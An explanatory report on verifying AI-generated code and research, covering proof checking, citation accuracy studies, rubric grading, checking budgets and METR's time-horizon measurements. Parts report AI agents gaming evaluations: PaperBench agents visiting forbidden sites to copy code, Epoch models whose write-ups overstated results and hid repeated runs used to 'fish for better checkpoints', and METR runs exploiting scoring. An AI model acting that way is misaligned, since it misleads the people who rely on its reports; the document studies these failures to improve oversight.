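Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should require proofs because any finite set of tests leaves some inputs unchecked. They had two models write single functions to given specifications, then try to prove their own code correct. If a model failed to do so, it tried to prove that its code was wrong for some input.

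| Model and benchmark | Passed the tests | Proved correct | Passed but undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Verina (189 tasks) | 75% | 15% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1, Verina | 72% | 19% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, VeriBench (153 tasks) | 39% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1, VeriBench | 29% | 1% | 28% |

The models proved none of the 382 test-passing programs wrong. Most of the undecided programs may be correct, so the gap between the second and third columns measures how hard proving was for these models. As Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't measure how often incorrect programs passed the tests. Newer models are much better at formal proof and would probably leave fewer programs undecided.

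A failed search can require more than three hours of proof checking for a single function, in addition to running the model. Each undecided program used up to 50 attempts at a proof and 50 at a counterexample, and the proof checker had up to two minutes to process each one. A team using this approach should set a limit in advance and return to testing and reading the code when a proof attempt reaches it.

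### A project whose proofs nobody read

Hickey's *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) makes the strongest case for replacing human reading with proof. In five weeks of evenings and weekends, Hickey used consumer AI subscriptions to direct a group of AI agents that produced application code, a compiler, a small operating layer and a processor design. The agents wrote all the hardware code, and the processor design went to a shared manufacturing run. The Lean proof checker examined every proof, and no person read any of them.

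Earlier verified systems of this kind took expert teams years. Hickey concludes that proof, once an extra burden, now makes it practical for one person to supervise so much AI work, because the proof checker rejects a faulty proof however convincing the agent's explanation sounds.

Hickey still had to decide what the system should do and whether the formal statements expressed it. The work began with a written objective. AI agents searched it for gaps and contradictions, then interviewed Hickey to settle the open questions. They set the acceptance criteria before building anything. Hickey also ruled on designs and kept control of irreversible actions.

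The agents restated each formal statement in simpler terms to make it easier to judge, and Lean checked that the original implied the simpler version. Readers can therefore trust the simpler version, but it may leave out part of what the agents proved.

People and agents also had to watch for errors outside the proofs. During two weeks of work on the project's mathematics, the log of mistakes caught by the proof checker and by agents checking each other reached entry 256. The mistakes included overstated measurements, outdated citations and faulty formal statements. No incorrect proof entered the record, but the record can't show mistakes that every check missed.

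The proofs also covered only part of the processor. In the design submitted on 10 August, 288 of the 902 flip-flops, which each store one bit, came from parts that Lean had checked. The other 614 came from hardware code that the agents wrote directly. Separate software confirmed that later versions of the design matched earlier ones, but that comparison could not detect a fault present in both.

Hickey is a specialist in formal methods and doesn't claim that other people would get the same results. The project also started from empty repositories, so the agents could choose designs that were easier to prove correct. A team changing an old payment system has to state what thousands of existing functions do before it can prove much about the new ones.

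The agents in Hickey's project wrote 22,679 lines of hardware code. Reading all of it at 200 lines an hour would take about 113 hours, so extending the proofs to more of the processor could save experts a lot of time.

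## Checking a research report or a multi-week project

A research report usually mixes claims from other people's work with results of its own, so no single test covers all of it. A checker can start with the shallowest question, which a program can mostly answer in minutes, and work up to deeper ones that can take an expert days. The table roughly estimates the effort of checking an invented report with 100 claims. Ninety cite a source, and ten come from the project's own experiment, which took 500 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor).

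| Check | Expert hours | Running total | An error that survives if checking stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each cited source exist? | 0.5 | 0.5 | A cited paper is real but found the opposite |
| Does the source support the claim? | 15 | 15.5 | A growth rate comes from the wrong column of a table |
| Do the numbers follow from the data? | 5 | 20.5 | The code that produced the data left out failed runs |
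| Does the code run and match the description? | 8 | 28.5 | The improvement was luck in a single run |
| Does the result replicate? | 4, plus at least 500 GPU-hours | 32.5 | The result is real but answers an easier question |
| Did the report answer the question? | 6 | 38.5 | The author and the checker both overlooked an important study |

These figures assume three minutes to look up each of ten broken links, ten minutes to check each cited claim and 30 minutes to check each of the project's own results. At $100 an hour, the whole check would cost $3,850 plus computing. Reading the sources takes the most time. Checking a random half of the 90 cited claims would save 7.5 hours, but if all 45 were sound, a reviewer could be 95% confident only that no more than four of the others were wrong.

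A ten-minute version of the last check is worth doing before the first, because a report on last year's sales doesn't answer a question about next year's, however good its citations are.

### How accurate citations and claims are

Some cited sources don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten models' answers to research questions. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the links didn't open. Between 3% and 13% of all links didn't open and also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, so those pages probably never existed.

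Deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that did a simpler search. The rate varied widely between agents, at 13.3% for Google's and 3.5% for OpenAI's. Most of these models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Invented links are also easy to remove. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of confirmed dead links in their final answers fell below 1%. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a website blocked automated visitors. Most of these links turned out to lead to real pages.

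Evaluators usually have a model extract each claim from a report, pair it with its source and judge whether the source supports it. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each pair 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. The average doesn't distinguish a report in which every claim has partial support from one in which half the claims have full support and half have none, since both average 0. The paper also gives the share of claims with full support, which would be 0% for the first report and 50% for the second.

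People tend to agree on whether a source supports a claim. In *DEER* (2025), two evaluators judged 100 randomly chosen claims with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Models can come close to human judgements. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), automated verdicts matched human ones 93% of the time. At least 15% to 20% of the claims in that study had no support in any page the AI system cited or retrieved, and these claims were less accurate than the rest. Because the automated and human verdicts differed 7% of the time, the true share of unsupported claims could be several points higher or lower.

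*DeepResearch Bench* (2025) counted an average of 111 effective citations per report from Google's agent. At ten minutes each, checking one report's citations would take more than 18 hours.

A well-supported claim can still be false if its source is outdated, disputed or chosen selectively. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) therefore had PhD-level specialists check claims against the wider literature. Each specialist chose questions in their own field and then checked AI reports that answered them. Huang and colleagues sampled 40 claims per report, favouring important and risky ones, and mixed in test claims with known answers.

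The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Of the 143 test claims, 120 contained planted errors, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists therefore caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, even though they knew the material included hidden tests.

The specialists did much better when they recorded their own verdicts and then reviewed an AI checker's verdicts and evidence. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over three rounds with increasingly strong AI checkers, though some of that gain may come from looking at the same claims again. In one round, the AI was wrong on 23 test claims that the specialists had judged correctly, and they changed to the wrong answer on only four. The radiologists in the mammography experiment were much easier to mislead, perhaps because they had not committed to a verdict first.

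Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. The rate for whole reports is probably lower, because the sample overrepresented risky claims. Experts spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims, or about 25 minutes each, including the later rounds. At that rate, checking the 90 cited claims in the invented report would take 38 hours instead of 15.

Huang and colleagues also built an AI checker that costs $1.16 per claim. It agreed with the final expert labels 83% of the time, but 14% of the claims it passed were unsupported. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but raised the share of passed claims that were unsupported to 24%. Either version is cheap enough to run on a whole report before a person checks a sample of the claims it passes.

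The share of reports with at least one error can be high even when most claims are sound. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared AI-written conclusions with systematic reviews, which combine the evidence from many studies. At least 94% of each system's conclusions contained a fact that the matching review didn't support. For o3-deep-research, one of the deep research agents, the reviews supported 60.9% of the facts. If unsupported facts were scattered at random, a conclusion with six facts would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. An unsupported fact may still be true, but more than half of the conclusions from each deep research agent also contained a fact that contradicted the review.

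### Grading against a rubric

A rubric divides a research task into small requirements that a grader can pass or fail. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. Its rubrics contain 8,316 requirements, which cover whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper. Before grading, the evaluators run each submission's code on a fresh machine to distinguish results the code produced from numbers the agent typed in.

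Each requirement has a weight, and the final score is a weighted average. Suppose a rubric gives the main experiment a weight of 3 and a side experiment a weight of 1. A submission that earns half the credit for the main experiment and full credit for the side experiment scores (3 × 50% + 1 × 100%) ÷ 4 = 62.5%.

Writing a rubric took an expert several full days, and it took multiple weeks to get from the first reading to approval by one of the paper's original authors. If the writing took 40 hours at $100 an hour, each rubric cost $4,000. Spread over the 646 runs in the study, the cost of all the rubrics would be about $124 per run, but someone checking a single project would pay the full $4,000.

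Grading one submission by hand took tens of hours. An AI judge based on the model o3-mini graded one for about $66, while producing a submission cost about $400. The judge was tested on five replication attempts that people had also graded. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed passes and false passes, was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. A more expensive model scored 0.84 at $830 per submission.

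The judge's errors don't necessarily average out. If it failed 17% of the requirements a submission met and passed 17% of those it didn't, a submission that met 20% of the requirements would score about 30%, and one that met 80% would score about 70%. The ranking would still be correct, but the gap would shrink from 60 points to about 40.

Grading only the code reduced the judge's cost to about $10. But code that looks right often fails to produce the right result, and the code-only scores had a correlation of just 0.48 with the full scores, so they explain less than a quarter of their variation.

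The best agent in the main PaperBench test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) used rubrics to grade work that the research group Epoch AI does regularly, such as planning research projects. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The tasks are different, so comparing the two scores doesn't directly measure progress. Hong and colleagues found that evaluating such work took more effort than most standard benchmarks do.

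AI checkers have improved a great deal since PaperBench. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how many errors they find in papers evaluating public policies. In July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% of the errors, up from about 30% for the best systems eighteen months earlier. The 99% figure comes from the part of the test with a single error per paper, and it doesn't count false alarms. The result suggests that a current model would make a better rubric judge than o3-mini, although finding errors in a paper is a different task from checking whether code meets a requirement.

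A better judge can't fix what is missing from the rubric. PaperBench rewards agents for matching the published results, so an agent could lose points for finding a mistake in the original paper and reporting the correct result, or for answering the same question with a better method.

A rubric also can't catch a problem that nobody listed. In ten PaperBench runs, agents used forbidden websites, a group that includes sites hosting the original authors' code. A separate program found these cases by searching the agents' logs, and the evaluators set their scores to zero. Without that check, copied code could have met the rubric's requirements. The checker should also mark the requirements whose failure would be fatal, so that a high average score can't hide such a failure.

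### Two projects where close reading changed the verdict

Nobody can list the expected results for an open question, so in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing for experiments.

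The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues report that this kind of grading takes experts days. These reviewers had already spent months working on the same questions, so an outside specialist would probably need longer.

The agents' work would have passed many lighter checks. The agents completed the engineering and supplied a script to reproduce all their results. A review of their code and logs found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool, recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against relying on this tool alone. It reports that reviewers who could see the project files as well as the paper exposed three kinds of failure.

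The faults were in the reasoning. One agent had to find a way to detect when a model for tabular data was becoming less accurate. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. The other agent trained models to write in a certain style, then measured success partly by counting words typical of that style. The reviewer warned that this measure could be circular, because the training encouraged those words.

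The agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, but mixed them with numerous minor ones, and mostly returned "Weak Reject". Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether these reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. But Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews, and the objections are specific enough for others to check. A blind conference review would have avoided this bias, but it would have been less thorough and less consistent. When the conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

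In the other project, the agents' descriptions of their work were misleading. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method. The comparison was with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. The apparent success of Sol's method depended on how closely the researchers looked:

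| Evidence examined | What it suggests about Sol's method |
|---|---|
| The write-up | The method is new and improves performance |
| The scores, read generously | It achieves 35% of the human method's gain |
| Scores after similar training times, without out-of-scope gains | It achieves 15% |
| The model's reasoning and earlier research | The small gain seems to come from copying existing methods |

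Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, although its write-up claimed that it did. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances of a lucky score. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above average. Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. While working, Fable 5 had described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model.

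Someone who read only the write-ups would have concluded both models had succeeded. Owen and Bye say a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which removes part of the benefit of using it. Checking for novelty also requires knowing what a model learned in training. GPT-6 Astra later got the highest score by partly recreating the human method without mentioning it in the write-up. It had probably seen that method in training.

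### When to rerun an experiment

Rerunning a long experiment can take as much computation as the first run because the computer has to repeat the same training steps. Outside a computer, repeating a six-month trial takes another six months. But the checker can skip the failed attempts before the final version, and those attempts may have used most of the project's budget.

Replicating a result can also take more runs than producing it did, because a single rerun doesn't show how much of the result was luck. Suppose a new method beats an old one by two points, with one run of each, and identical runs have a standard deviation of two points. The standard error of the difference is then 2.8 points, so the improvement could easily be chance. Running each method eight times would reduce the standard error to one point, but would take 16 runs instead of the original two.

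Cheaper checks can rule out particular errors:

| Check | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score the saved model on new test questions | Whether it did well only on the original questions | Whether another training run would do as well |
| Repeat the first hour and compare it with the saved log | Whether the code and settings match the logged run | Whether the final result is right |
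| Remove the new component and rerun a small version | Whether the component does anything at that size | Whether the effect is the same at full size |
| Recalculate the main table from the saved results | Whether the reported numbers follow from the data | Whether the experiment produced valid data |

A small rerun is most informative when the claimed effect is large and should appear at any size. Finding the effect is useful evidence, but if it doesn't appear, the test may have been too weak to detect it. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues overlooked this when they abandoned promising ideas after tests on small datasets.

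Starace and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours to run each submission, but the agents' scripts took an average of 5.5 minutes. Complete replications could take much longer, because most of these attempts met only a small share of the requirements.

A checker can examine intermediate results only if the agent saves them. Whoever commissions the project should ask at the start for logs of every run, including failed ones, and for models saved at regular intervals. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) provides instructions for this kind of project. The agents change one variable per experiment, run quick tests before full ones, and record all progress in one report. A checker can then pick a few experiments at random and rerun only those. Zimmer and colleagues still expect the researcher to review the work rigorously when high certainty matters.

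The full transcript of an agent's work can reveal problems that its report omits, such as repeated runs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transect* (2026) warns that reconstructing events from a long transcript can take a lot of time and expertise, and that AI summaries of transcripts can be wrong. A checker with limited time can start with a specific question, such as how many times the agent ran the experiment behind the main result, and read the passages that answer it.

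## Setting the checking budget and reporting what remains uncertain

A checker can nearly always do more, for example by reading another lemma or rerunning another experiment. The next check is worth doing if the loss it would prevent, on average, is larger than its cost:

**chance of a serious flaw × sensitivity × loss if the flaw gets through > cost of the check**

Suppose a check takes 40 hours, the output has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the checker would recognise that flaw 70% of the time. The check then has a 7% chance of catching a serious flaw, so it is worth doing only if accepting the flaw would be worse than losing about 570 hours of work (40 ÷ 0.07). Checkers can estimate the chance of a flaw from audits of similar outputs, and their chance of recognising it from tests with planted errors.

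False alarms and repairs raise the threshold above which a loss justifies the check. If the checker wrongly objects to 10% of sound outputs and each objection takes 20 hours to clear up, false alarms add an average of 1.8 hours per check. If repairing a real flaw takes 50 hours, catching it saves the loss minus the repair time, so the check is worthwhile if the loss is above about 650 hours. If someone would have to repair the flaw anyway, the repair doesn't count against the check, and the threshold is about 600 hours.

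### Deciding when to stop

Each check that finds no flaws lowers the chance that the output is flawed, so the next check prevents less harm on average. The table shows the effect of repeating the 40-hour check with a new checker each time, ignoring false alarms and repairs.

| Check | Chance of a flaw beforehand | The check pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 570 hours |
| Second | 3.2% | 1,770 hours |
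| Third | 1.0% | 5,770 hours |
| Fourth | 0.3% | 19,100 hours |

The later rows assume that the checkers miss flaws independently. If the second checker would recognise only 30% of the flaws that the first one missed, the second check is worthwhile only above about 4,100 hours. A different kind of check is often a better use of the time.

How many checks are worth doing depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the decision. If a team can reverse a software change in an afternoon, a missed flaw might waste 100 hours, and even the first check isn't worth doing. Releasing the change to a few users would test it with less effort. A flaw in a chip design that has gone to the factory might waste 10,000 hours, which justifies three checks.

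With that much at stake, the team might prefer to discard an unchecked design, in which case the rule puts too high a value on a check. If a sound design is worth 500 hours, accepting one unchecked loses 550 hours on average. Accepting it only after a clean first check gains 150 hours, or 110 after subtracting the 40 hours the check takes. The check therefore gains 110 hours compared with discarding the design, rather than the 660 it gains compared with accepting the design unchecked.

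Some losses, such as a patient's death, have no agreed equivalent in hours. The team can instead set a limit on the chance of a flaw and keep checking until the output meets it. In the table, meeting a 1% limit takes two clean checks.

Stopping partway through a proof makes sense only if some parts are riskier than others. If a single error is equally likely to be in any of 200 steps, the last step is as worth reading as the first. In the earlier example of a 200-step proof, half the risk was in new lemmas that take ten hours to read, and half was in routine steps that take 30 hours. With a 10% chance of a flaw and 70% sensitivity, the new lemmas are worth reading if the loss from a missed flaw exceeds about 290 hours, and the routine steps if it exceeds about 830. Background reading finds no errors by itself, so the time it takes should be counted with the steps it makes readable.

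### How grading errors distort a comparison

When the purpose is to compare two models, the checker's mistakes matter through their effect on the difference between the scores. If the checker treats both models alike:

**measured difference = true difference × (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)**

The earlier checker passes 30% of flawed outputs and fails 10% of sound ones. If 60% of model A's outputs and 50% of model B's are sound, it passes an average of 66% of A's outputs and 60% of B's. The measured difference is six points instead of ten, but A still ranks above B.

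The order can reverse if B's mistakes are harder to spot. If the same checker passes half of B's flawed outputs, B's measured rate is 70%, four points above A's. The order reverses whenever the checker passes more than 42% of B's flawed outputs, and a larger sample only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. AI judges could plausibly have such unequal error rates, since they tend to overrate models weaker than themselves.

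Faulty answer keys also make strong models hard to tell apart. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is practically impossible without cheating. From 2024, leading models all scored between 88% and 93%, so close together that the differences could be noise.

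### More outputs or deeper checks

A team with 400 expert hours to compare models A and B could check many outputs lightly or a few deeply. The table assumes the same true rates of 60% and 50%, and 200 hours for each model.

| | One-hour check | Eight-hour check |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs per model | 200 | 25 |
| False acceptances | 30% | 5% |
| False rejections | 10% | 2% |
| Average measured difference | 6.0 points | 9.3 points |
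| Standard error of the difference | 4.8 points | 14.0 points |
| The order reverses if B's false acceptance rate exceeds | 42% | 24% |

The light check shrinks the measured difference but reduces the noise much more. A quick way to compare such plans is to multiply the number of outputs by the square of the shrinkage factor, which gives 72 for the light check (200 × 0.6²) and 22 for the deep one (25 × 0.93²). Neither plan is big enough to detect the difference reliably. A four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference would take about 1,000 hours per model with the light check and 3,500 with the deep one.

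Light checks are suitable for comparing two versions of the same model, because their mistakes are probably alike. Deep checks are safer when one model writes more persuasively than the other. The team could test whether the light check favours B by deeply checking outputs that the light check accepted. In the reversed example, 18% of A's accepted outputs and 36% of B's would be flawed. Reliably detecting that gap would take nearly 100 deep checks per model, about four times the whole budget.

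Producing the outputs also costs money. A PaperBench submission costs roughly $400, and at that price the 350 extra outputs in the light plan would cost $140,000, far more than the experts' time at $100 an hour.

Giving both models the same tasks makes the comparison more precise without adding outputs to check. If their results have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, the gain in precision is the same as from doubling the number of outputs.

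Repeating the same task helps much less than adding a new one. METR normally runs a model six times on each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last group, six runs of one task give about as much information about GPT-5's overall success rate as 1.4 runs on different tasks. Extra runs add little work when a program grades them, but a person's grading time is better spent on new tasks.

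### METR's November 2026 update

METR faced these choices in its latest evaluation of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The evaluation separates tasks with checkable answers from tasks that are hard to score. On new, harder checkable tasks, the best models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, meaning they succeed half the time on tasks of that length. Models are also improving on the hard-to-score tasks, though the evidence for this comes from people's judgements.

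For its earlier suite of checkable tasks, METR used automatic scoring backed by human review. Language models, keyword searches and staff flagged runs that might have exploited the scoring without doing the task. Several reviewers then examined the flagged runs and corrected their scores. Estimating how much cheating went unflagged would require checking a random sample of the other runs.

In one of the hard-to-score tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

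A count of useful designs would therefore show no progress. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* explains that if every experiment or idea falls below the acceptance threshold, users may see no progress even while each generation of models gets closer to it. Grading on a scale shows the improvement. The grades still depend on where one organisation's staff set the bar, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

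Progress on checkable tasks may be a poor guide to progress on other tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI notes that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much.

### Estimating how hard a long task is

A time horizon also depends on knowing how long each task takes a person. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most tasks in its earlier suite and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it had no reliable times, it used experts' estimates or times from quality-assurance tests. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the times for long tasks are more often guesses. The November update added tasks with far longer estimated times, which matter most for the strongest models but are the hardest to time.

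The earlier suite had too few long tasks for those models. METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate at different task lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%. If the model solves almost every task, it produces too few failures to locate that point. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR, using a figure of about 14.5 hours, told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate to eight or 20 hours.

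More short tasks wouldn't have helped. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that Opus 4.6 solved 94% of tasks lasting 16 minutes to about an hour, so its 98% success rate on 82 tasks under four minutes adds almost no information. METR later labeled all measurements above 16 hours on that suite unreliable.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans affect METR's time horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including uncertainty about these times widens the intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although it could be wrong if METR gave the harder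 tasks to more skilled people.

Other corrections have the opposite effect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that noise in the human times may inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for it could lower them by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Applying only one of these corrections would be misleading.

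The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for the systems than two-minute tasks. Extending a system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

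Better timing would be expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it. One published estimate is that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and easily cost over $1 million. At METR's minimum rate, 3,200 hours would cost only $160,000, so the estimate presumably assumes much better-paid specialists or many failed attempts. If models' horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will also grow about fourfold while a suite that takes seven months to build is being made.

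### What cheaper evaluations stop measuring

An evaluator who can't afford to grade long outputs in full has several ways to save, and each leaves something out.

| Choice | What it stops measuring |
|---|---|
| Use shorter tasks | Whether the model can keep a long piece of work consistent |
| Score only the outcome | Faults that the final test doesn't cover |
| Compare pairs of outputs | Whether either output is good enough to use |
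| Grade fewer outputs | Rare failures and small differences |

METR treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before.

Outcome-only scoring usually makes a model look more capable than it is. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole, and METR's *Notes* include the study in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed their tests. Outcome-only scoring also limits the evaluation to tasks with outcomes that a program can score.

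Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this selection makes models look far more capable than they are in real work. At an 80% success rate, Naam's benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a separate index of capabilities, and some tasks inside the companies may have been impossible. But OpenAI reports that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, so some gap seems likely.

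Comparing pairs saves little time on long outputs, because the grader still has to read both. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a comparison that takes less time to grade. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour results after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The script's running time is easy to measure, so nobody has to grade a long report. But this was a pilot with a single task, and it measured people working with a model, which may not predict what the model can do alone.

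Grading fewer outputs keeps the quality of each verdict, but a small sample easily misses rare faults.

### A reporting template

A published error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the outputs got into the evaluation. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that updating its tasks without rigid selection criteria slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. The report should therefore cover the choice of tasks as well as the choice of outputs to check. Here is a completed template for an invented evaluation:

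| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did the team check? | 80 of the 600 bug fixes that a model wrote in October, reading each in full for flaws serious enough to block its release |
| How did it select them? | The 600 cover every customer request that month except 40 that the model declined. A random number generator chose the 80 after all the fixes were final |
| Who checked them? | Two engineers from outside the project, who read 40 each without seeing any AI review |
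| How sensitive were the checkers? | They found 28 of 40 known errors from earlier fixes, or 70% (95% interval: 53% to 83%). A recheck removed false alarms |
| What is the result? | Six of the 80 had serious flaws. After correcting for missed errors, the estimate is 11%, with an interval of 3% to 29% at a confidence level of at least 90% |

Without the correction, the team would have reported a serious-flaw rate of 7.5%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 16%. The corrected estimate implies that about 56 of the 520 unread fixes have serious flaws, along with two or three of the fixes that the engineers read and passed. The estimate also helps the team set its next checking budget. If reading a fix takes five hours, reading another is worthwhile if a serious flaw would cause more than about 67 hours of extra work.
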